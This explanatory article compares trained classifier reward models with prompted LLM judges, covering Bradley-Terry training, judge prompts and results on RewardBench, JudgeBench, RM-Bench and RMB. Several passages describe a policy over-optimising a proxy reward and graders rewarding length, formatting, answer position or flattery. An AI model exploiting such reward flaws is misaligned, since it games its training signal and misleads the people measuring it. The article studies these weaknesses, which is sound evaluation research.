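# LLM judges and trained reward models: which scores AI answers better as foundation models improve

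## How a trained reward model and a prompted judge score an answer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers need to know which of its answers are good, both to measure the model and to train it further. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers hand most of this grading to other language models. To build a classifier reward model, the older kind of grader, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number, then train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The newer kind, the prompted judge or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general model such as GPT-4 that is asked in plain words to rate or compare answers, with no training for that job. In 2024 classifiers clearly led the main public benchmark. Since 2025, frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, have matched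 or beaten them as judges on several newer tests. Whether that reversal is real and matters for training depends a good deal on how each kind of grader produces its score.

An error in a score does more harm in some uses than in others. In evaluation, a developer compares two models' average scores on the same questions, and a wrong score misleads whoever reads the result. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers to one prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, so a bad score spoils only one answer. Rejection sampling selects answers in the same way, but the developers then train on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats such data selection as one of the main uses of reward models, along with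 inference and policy training. In policy training, the model being trained, called the policy, answers many prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score overrates something, the policy learns to produce more of it.

Malik and colleagues ran a crude test of what a bad reward signal does to a policy. They trained three classifiers on data with the preferred and rejected answers deliberately swapped, then used each with PPO on a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tests. With the worst classifier, the average fell to 38.0 even at the policy's best checkpoint. The other two left it at 54.2 and 56.4, so a bad signal does not always do visible damage. A fairly good signal can also fail, though more slowly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls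 the reward "at best a proxy objective", and a policy trained against a proxy for long enough tends to over-optimise, meaning its score keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI applied one at every token when it trained InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

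### The classifier reward model

A reward model is trained on human preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer for every possible pair, which makes six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The labels are noisy, as these labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The labels also usually don't record how much better the chosen answer was. Meta included that information for Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training formula but, according to Lambert, removed the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw less benefit from it after scaling up.

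At each token, an ordinary language model turns the text it has read so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer then converts the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a much smaller linear one, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the reward, r. In one of the early systems, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the new layer began with random weights on top of the policy's own network, because grading text requires an understanding of language. The network beneath the new layer is called the backbone, and it provides most of the reward model's knowledge of the world.

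What turns these sums into a grader is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If the strength is written as e^r, so that r can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(answer 1 preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

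where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people really made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the classifier gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the preference probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability of the human choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability given to the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. When the chosen answer already leads by 3, the loss is only 0.05 and training barely changes the scores. *From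 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8 and the probability and loss unchanged, so training doesn't fix where zero lies. Because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, the added constant can also differ between prompts. A poem that scores 2.0 therefore isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1.0. Developers set the zero themselves. OpenAI shifted the scores of its InstructGPT reward model so that answers written by the labellers averaged 0. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks before comparing several reward models on the same answers, because each model has its own range.

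None of this is a problem for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the answers matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows formally that a model that orders answers correctly is good enough for optimisation by sampling, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Reinforcement learning is more demanding, because the size of the reward affects the size of the update. Giving each answer a single score also assumes that preferences follow a consistent order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, and the classifier has to compromise. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation of a messier process, which seems right.

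### The prompted judge

A prompted judge is a language model instructed to evaluate answers, with no special layer or loss of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method, mostly with GPT-4. Its comparison prompt contains the user's question and two answers, and tells the model to act as an impartial judge. The model is told to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour an answer for its length or position. It must then give a short explanation followed by a code letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. A program searches the output for that letter. The explanation is optional, but its position matters because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so reasoning can change the verdict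 only if it comes first.

Prompted LLM judges became popular because GPT-4 agreed with expert human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Excluding votes where either side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

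The simplest of the several ways to get a verdict from a judge model is to have it rate one answer alone. In a typical template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes a step-by-step analysis and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. This form is the closest to what a classifier does, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute ratings are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

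Comparing two answers makes small differences easier to see, but the number of possible pairs grows quadratically, so sixteen answers make 120 pairs. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues used the same model to generate two very similar answers to each question, then had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%, and when they were inconsistent, they mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because people could sometimes hardly tell the answers apart either. The cautious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of comparisons.

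The third option is to put several answers into one prompt and ask the judge to pick the best, as Malik and colleagues do with four. One call then replaces six pairwise calls, but the judge has to process more text at once.

A developer can add a reference solution to any of these prompts. This helps most where the judge would otherwise accept a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when it wasn't shown the misleading answers. Telling it to solve the question first cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the question in a separate call, then adding that solution to the prompt as the reference, cut them to 3. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the drop is large and required no information from outside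 GPT-4.

### The trained judge

A trained judge falls between these two. It is a language model that developers have trained to write an assessment and then a verdict. Like a prompted judge, it keeps the ordinary output layer and produces text, but like a classifier, it has learned from examples of grading. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 by fine-tuning Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. A later example is Themis, described in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025). Its prompt supplies grading guidelines for the type of request, and Themis selects criteria, scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each, and combines these into a weighted overall score. If there is a reference answer, the prompt includes it as an example of a level-four response, with a warning that other good answers may exist.

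Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Zhong and colleagues place general models and specially trained ones together under "generative reward", and Lambert uses "generative reward modeling" as another name for LLM-as-a-judge. The distinction between prompted and trained judges matters because they can improve for different reasons. If a prompted judge improves, the general model underneath has improved, or the prompt has. When a trained judge improves, the cause may be the grading data, which would be an argument for training evaluators.

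### How benchmarks grade both kinds

Benchmarks for evaluators need answers of known quality. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, in which each item is a prompt with two answers, one verified to be better than the other, such as working code and the same code with a bug. A trained reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. A prompted judge can compare the two answers directly or rate each in turn. The final score is the percentage of items the evaluator gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

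RewardBench 2, the successor from Malik and colleagues, mostly uses sets of four answers with only one correct, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room between chance and a strong evaluator. The resulting score, best-of-4 accuracy, is not interchangeable with accuracy on pairs. An evaluator that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time scores 90% on pairs, but its score on sets of four can be anywhere from 70%, if it never makes more than one of the three possible mistakes on the same set, to 90%, if it always makes all three together.

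A classifier fits the four-answer format directly, since it scores each answer and the highest-scoring one counts as its choice. Malik and colleagues tried two procedures for judges. One shows the judge all four answers and asks for the best, and the other asks for a separate rating of each answer from 1 to 10. They reported whichever procedure worked better for each model. When rating, a judge often gives its top rating to more than one answer, so they award half a point if the correct answer ties for the top with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

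One part of RewardBench 2 tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. It uses questions with many valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is bigger than the spread among the right ones. The rest of the benchmark counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, although the difference would affect a policy being trained on the scores.

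### What follows from the design

A classifier reads the prompt and answer together and produces a score in one pass through its network. A judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning needs roughly 300 more passes, one after another, and comparing a pair of answers in both orders doubles that. The classifier can also be much smaller than the model it is used to train. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly to save computing and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

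A classifier's score is continuous, so exact ties are rare, whereas Malik and colleagues found that judges "typically lack granularity" and tend to give several answers the same rating. Their best-of-N experiments drew sixteen answers per prompt, and on a ten-point scale some of those must share a rating. If the best answers tie, the choice among them is random, and in reinforcement learning a tie carries no information about which answer the policy should move towards. Methods described by Zhong and colleagues partly solve this by using the model's probability for the verdict token as the score. A judge that puts 0.8 on "A" and 0.2 on "B" then yields 0.8 instead of just "A". These methods require access to the probabilities, and a judge that has already reasoned its way to a conclusion may put nearly all of the probability on one letter.

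A trained reward model takes its criteria from its training labels, so changing them requires new labels and another round of training. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which it says is what it really cared about, but the reward model had learned from the earlier instructions. With a prompted judge, a developer can make the same change by editing a sentence, and can write a different list of criteria, called a rubric, for every prompt. The judge may not follow those instructions, however. Zheng and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, but in their test with near-identical answers, about a third of its verdicts still changed when the answers were swapped.

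## The case that trained classifiers score better

When people choose between two answers, they draw many distinctions that nobody has put into words, such as how much detail is too much for a given question. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of these choices can learn such distinctions directly. An LLM judge has to infer any that its prompt leaves out, and it may not follow the ones the prompt includes. The ratings used to train the LLM also shape its judgments, but those raters may have wanted something different. The classifier is also trained on the same task it later performs, which is to put the better answer above the worse one.

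Scoring answers depends partly on convention, especially for refusals, because general knowledge can't settle exactly when a chatbot should stop helping. RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark from Lambert and colleagues, includes harmful requests, where the refusal counts as the better answer, and harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the helpful answer does. The classifier UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests and 21% of the offensive ones, but it preferred the helpful answer for 95% of the harmless ones. Another classifier, ArmoRM, scored 93%, 97% and 87%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which for UltraRM focused on helpfulness and paid little attention to safety. A classifier therefore learns when to prefer a refusal from its training data, which is an advantage only if the developer's data reflect the right policy.

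### RewardBench in 2024

RewardBench's main score comes mostly from four sections of answer pairs. Chat (358 pairs) tests whether a model can recognise a thorough, correct reply to an open-ended request. Chat Hard (456) consists of trick questions and answers that differ subtly in whether they follow the instruction. Safety (740) covers refusals. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct maths solutions and working code with faulty versions, and many of the code pairs differ by only a token or two. A fifth section, Prior Sets, collects test data from older preference datasets and has half the weight of the others, partly because its data are noisy.

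ArmoRM had the highest score in the table, 89.0. It has 8 billion parameters and a modified output layer that scores several aspects of an answer. The best open judges were Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Prometheus 8x7B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a prompted judge almost nine times as large as ArmoRM, scored 75.4. Prometheus scored 75.3, even though it was trained as a judge.

Some closed judges came much closer, but several of their published scores are not comparable with ArmoRM's because they leave out Prior Sets, a section on which every model did fairly badly. The table therefore includes a plain average of the four main sections.

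| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of these four | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B (classifier) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed judge) | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 preview (closed judge) | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (closed judge) | 94.7 | 60.3 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
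| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (open judge) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Prometheus 8x7B (open trained judge) | 93.0 | 47.1 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

On the four shared sections, ArmoRM leads Gemini by 2.7 points, much less than its lead over the open judges. Gemini's score is also uncertain. Lambert and colleagues list the same version of the model a second time with a lower score of 80.7, mostly because its Chat Hard score falls from 80.6 to 63.5. But ArmoRM was exceptional among classifiers. FsfairX, a more ordinary one of the same size, scored 83.6, slightly below GPT-4. In 2024, then, a small specialised model beat large open judges easily and the best closed ones narrowly.

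Removing Chat Hard barely helps the open judges, even though the section could be seen as unfair to judges. About 70% of its pairs (319 of 456) come from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool LLM judges, for instance by pairing a correct answer with a polished answer to a slightly different question. Prometheus did worse than chance on this section. Without it, ArmoRM's lead over Llama-3-70B-Instruct only shrinks from about 15 points to about 14, since Llama also trailed by 23 points on Safety and 19 on Reasoning. ArmoRM's lead over Gemini, which beat it on Chat Hard, grows to nearly 5 points. The adversarial pairs were hard for classifiers too. Starling-RM-34B, one of the larger ones, got only 31% right in the biggest adversarial subset.

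These results come from models that are now more than two years old. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his 2026 book, Lambert still writes that generative reward models, in which he includes prompted judges, "tend to be behind existing reward models" on tests of this kind. He helped build both RewardBench and its successor, so he knows the field's scores well. But he gives no numbers for this claim, and the works on generative reward models that he cites with it date from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

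### What better preference data achieved

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI provide much stronger evidence for classifiers in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They suspected that open classifiers had stopped improving because of their training data. Sixteen of the twenty best open models on RewardBench shared a base model or had been fine-tuned on very similar data. The team therefore kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the preference pairs, collecting 40 million from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million.

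The first stage of the curation combined human and machine labels over eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a note on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to decide. Human annotators used the notes to pick the better answer for a subset of "gold" pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult frontier models but not leave the decision to them.

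The team then trained a classifier on machine-labelled "silver" pairs and tested it on the gold ones to find its weak spots. For each gold pair, the classifier gave a probability p to the answer that the annotators preferred. If p was 0.5 or less, the classifier had got the pair wrong, and the program fetched eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. If p was higher, it fetched 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a p of 0.7 brought in three pairs and a p of 0.95 only one. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The program added the newly labelled pairs to the silver set, and the next round began.

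The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. If the prediction of the best classifier from stage one matched a pair's original label, the pair could stay in the dataset without relabelling. If not, the language models judged the pair, again using human-labelled examples as a guide. A second classifier, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. The process discarded about 14 million pairs. For an experimental version of the model, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and trained on those as well, which improved the scores further. Many of the original labels were apparently the wrong way round, although the team did not check the swapped pairs by hand.

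The main model has 8 billion parameters and is built on Llama 3.1. It scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and 80.0 on JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers to difficult questions where one answer is objectively correct. The experimental version scored 86.5 and 83.4 on the same benchmarks. Across seven benchmarks, the main model averaged 85.8, while the best earlier open classifier, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. A version with 1.7 billion parameters also beat that older model, averaging 75.2.

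Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared these classifiers with several groups of judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two prompted judges with scores on all seven benchmarks, averaged 70.4 and 70.8. The RewardBench 2 comparison also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best of these scored 77.2. Another group was trained judges, such as DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, EvalPlanner and J1, but many of their scores are missing. The JudgeBench comparison included reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One of them, o3-mini at its highest effort setting, scored 86.2 and beat both versions of the classifier. The classifier was better on JudgeBench's knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5) but far behind on code, where o3-mini made no mistakes. All of these judges date from the middle of 2025 or earlier.

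If classifiers have an edge because they learn what people like, it should be largest where answers can be judged only by taste. One of the seven benchmarks comes close to testing this: PPE Preference, in which evaluators predict 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The Skywork classifier predicted 77.3% of them, GPT-4o 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. The prediction holds for Skywork but not for the earlier open classifiers in the same comparison. They scored between 59% and 64%, below GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, so training on preferences evidently doesn't guarantee accurate predictions when the preferences are poor.

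In the team's smaller experiments, human labels made the difference. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. In the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points more than having them label unaided. These results fit the case for classifiers, because the human choices contained information that the language models couldn't supply from a prompt.

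A further experiment complicates that reading. The team gave the same annotators three comparable batches of data and varied the help they received. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, a gain smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points the team had already found between the batches. With the machine-written notes the score rose to 72.1, and with the full procedure, including search engines and frontier models, it rose to 74.2. So most of the benefit came from careful checking with AI assistance, and very little from unaided human opinion. Some of what the classifier learned probably came from frontier models, through the annotators. The team says cost and access limits kept it from using the latest reasoning models as automatic labellers, so the experiments don't show whether those models would still need human help.

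Two other results count against giving the data all the credit. The same 26 million pairs produced a weaker classifier on a Qwen3 backbone of the same size, which got 78.2 on RewardBench 2 and 73.4 on JudgeBench, about six points below the main model on each. Better pairs also taught the main model to order answers very well, but it did less well on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests the size of the gaps between scores. It got 81.2 there, while a 70-billion-parameter classifier from the benchmark's developers got 88.3.

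### An independent test

Developers choose which of their results to publish, and a model trained on tens of millions of public pairs may have seen some benchmark questions in training. Such overlap is least likely for RewardBench 2, whose developers collected new prompts from people. In October 2026, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) provided an outside check on both concerns by comparing an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with two prompted judges from the Qwen3 family. Nandakishore fixed the analysis plan before scoring any test items and published the individual predictions.

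| Evaluator | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 (without ties) | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (classifier) | 97.6 | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (prompted judge) | 86.8 | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted judge) | 77.8 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| CLM 8B (embedding model) | 54.9 | 35.1 | 47.5 |
| CLM 8B with retrained output layers | 52.1 | 38.7 | 53.5 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The classifier beats a judge of its own size by 15 to 20 points and one four times larger by 11 to 15. Its JudgeBench score is below the 80.0 and 83.4 that its developers reported for their two versions. Nandakishore used 70% of the items and shortened the longest texts, and the benchmark's margin of error is several points, so the shortfall from 80.0 may be noise, though a drop from 83.4 would be harder to explain as noise.

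The classifier was also more consistent and faster. Reversing the order of the answers changed its choice in 0.2% of cases, compared with 22% for Qwen3-8B. This consistency is expected because the classifier scores each answer separately. On the same Apple M5 Max, it took about a quarter of a second for a typical RewardBench item, and Qwen3-8B took three times as long.

These comparisons put the judges at a disadvantage, though. Both Qwen3 models had to give a one-line verdict of at most 64 tokens, and the smaller one ran with its reasoning mode off, so neither could work through a maths problem before choosing. Nandakishore didn't test a frontier model and says the results set no bound on how one would perform. The results are good evidence that preference training beats prompting when both models are of modest size and the judge can't reason before answering. Developers who need millions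 of cheap scores often work under those conditions.

The study mainly examined a third kind of evaluator, a trained model called CLM, short for contrastive language model. It represents the question and the candidate answers as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for meaning, and picks the answer by similarity. Like the classifier, CLM generates no text and almost never changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, but its accuracy was close to guessing on everything except the easier tests. Nandakishore then trained new output layers for CLM on 10,000 preference pairs and left the network underneath unchanged, which moved the scores by a few points in either direction. This is only weak evidence against preference training, since 10,000 pairs is far fewer than Skywork's 26 million. It does suggest that giving a verdict without writing text is no advantage in accuracy,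 and that the Skywork classifier's scores come from what its whole network has learned.

### Style and substance

Critics plausibly argue that classifiers could score well without judging well, because the training loss rewards any feature that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If raters tend to choose longer and better formatted answers, a classifier can lower its loss by learning to favour length and formatting, which is easier than learning to tell whether a proof is valid. Lambert and colleagues tried to guard against the simplest version of this problem, a preference for length, by ensuring that the better answers in RewardBench were not longer than the worse ones. But benchmarks of that generation still often took the better answer from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model, so an evaluator could do well by recognising the stronger model's style.

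In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the two. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer for most questions. For general chat, they had it insert factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For maths and code, they sampled answers until they had one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in three styles: a short version, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

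Each question has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the styles match. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, so an evaluator that simply gives more elaborate answers higher scores will still be correct. Hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

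In one example, the classifier URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the true sentence.

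Liu, Yao and colleagues found the same thing across the benchmark when they tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best average, the first-generation Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score was below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it fell to 28% on Hard maths questions and 31% on Hard code questions. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron reward model, with 340 billion parameters, still scored only 56.1% on Hard.

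This is convincing evidence against the classifiers of 2024, but the experiment included no prompted judges, so it can't show that they would have been less affected by style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later listed average RM-Bench scores of 73.1 for GPT-4o and 74.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only a few points above that first Skywork model's 70.1.

Defenders of trained classifiers reply that a bias toward style comes from the training data, and that better data can remove it. Skywork's second generation comes close to testing this directly, because it includes a classifier of the same size and Llama 3.1 backbone family as the model that scored 46.6% on Hard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that this classifier, trained on the new data, scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, and that the experimental version reached 93.5% on Hard. The drop from Normal to Hard, where the wrong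 answer is more elaborate, shrank from 28 points to between 3 and 9. However, good data help a weak model less. The smallest classifier in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same pairs and still lost 23 points between Normal and Hard.

Nandakishore's results also support the reply. The Skywork classifier averaged 92.3 on RM-Bench, close to the 92.8 its developers reported, while Qwen3-32B got 72.6. In pairs from all the benchmarks where the correct answer was shorter, the classifier wrongly chose the longer answer 8% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B. On length, at least, the charge now applies more to the small prompted judge than to the classifier. However, RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a classifier that has stopped rewarding those could still reward a confident tone or flattery of the user.

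## The case that frontier judges have overtaken them

An invalid proof can be as fluent and well formatted as a valid one. To tell them apart, a grader has to find the false step, which takes much of the skill needed to write the proof. If that holds generally, the models that can solve the most problems will be the best graders of difficult answers. Frontier models solve far more problems than the open models on which most public classifiers are built, which typically have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Frontier models can also work through a problem in writing before giving a verdict, whereas a classifier has to score the answer in one pass. And a developer can improve a prompted judge by switching to a better model, but has to train a new classifier to benefit from a better backbone.

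This argument works best for answers that are right or wrong. It gives little reason to think that a frontier model can predict which of two good poems people will prefer, and Skywork's success at predicting Chatbot Arena votes suggests that preference training helps more with such judgments. Even for right and wrong answers, the argument assumes that judging is about as hard as solving, which isn't always true. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much faster than solving it.

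### JudgeBench and RMB in late 2024

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested evaluators on difficult questions of this kind. They had GPT-4o answer questions with known answers several times each, and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then paired right answers with wrong ones to the same question, reasoning that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, their style is similar, and an evaluator can't succeed by recognising the better writer. Some answers had failed the automatic grading only because of their format, so the team had GPT-4o-mini grade everything again and removed any answer on which the two methods disagreed.

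That left 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition maths and 42 on programming. Judges see each pair in both orders and earn a point if they pick the right answer both times, or pick it once and call a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would therefore score 25%, while a classifier that guessed would score 50%, because order doesn't affect its scores.

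| Evaluator | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort (prompted judge) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| o1-preview (prompted judge) | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prompted judge) | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
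| Skywork 70B judge (trained judge) | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (prompted judge) | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |

The five classifiers that Tan and colleagues tested did well compared with ordinary chat models and trained judges, scoring between 59% and 64%. Of the chat models and judges, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the best classifier. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first. Most trained judges did far worse, with PandaLM the lowest at 13%.

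The reasoning models reversed this. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the best classifier by 11 points. Two models from January 2025 also beat it, o3-mini by 17 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 9. The difference was greatest in programming, where four of the five classifiers scored 50% and the fifth 55%, while o3-mini got all 42 pairs right. Deciding whether a program works often means tracing what it does on particular inputs, and these classifiers showed almost no sign that they could do that in one pass.

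Liu, Zeng and colleagues list o3-mini at 86.2, the unweighted average of its scores in the table's four categories. Weighting each category by its number of pairs lowers the score to 80.9, because 44% of the pairs test knowledge, o3-mini's weakest category. This weighting would narrow o3-mini's lead over their second-generation Skywork classifier, because knowledge would count for more and code for less.

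Tan and colleagues also tested whether models that are better at solving questions are also better at judging answers, by asking four models to answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a little better at judging, solving 40.3% and judging 47.1%. The overall scores are close, but there are large differences within some subjects. In programming, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while in maths GPT-4o solved 58.9% and judged 75.0%. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because a judge can guess between two answers and a solver usually has many more ways to be wrong.

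A second experiment supports the link better. The team built another 270 pairs from questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered inconsistently. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on the new ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. This suggests that a model is a poor judge of questions it can't reliably answer.

Solving ability helps a judge a great deal, but other things matter too. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scored 62.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, scored 40.9% as a judge. The rule about answer order probably explains part of that gap. But the classifier also beat GPT-4o, a much stronger problem solver, so a weak model can learn to recognise good answers that it might not be able to write.

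*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used more everyday requests and also found that judges ranked highest. The team collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4-turbo then listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have and scored every answer on a five-point scale. The team used those scores to make more than 18,000 pairs of answers, and lists in which an evaluator has to rank one good answer above each of several worse ones.

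Averaged over both formats, GPT-4o scored 73.8% and the open model Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 72.3%. The best classifier, Starling-RM-34B, came third with 71.2%, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ArmoRM, which had ranked first on the original RewardBench, scored 64.6%. Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.64 between the judges' scores on the helpfulness questions and the same models' Chatbot Arena rankings, so better chat models tended to be better judges.

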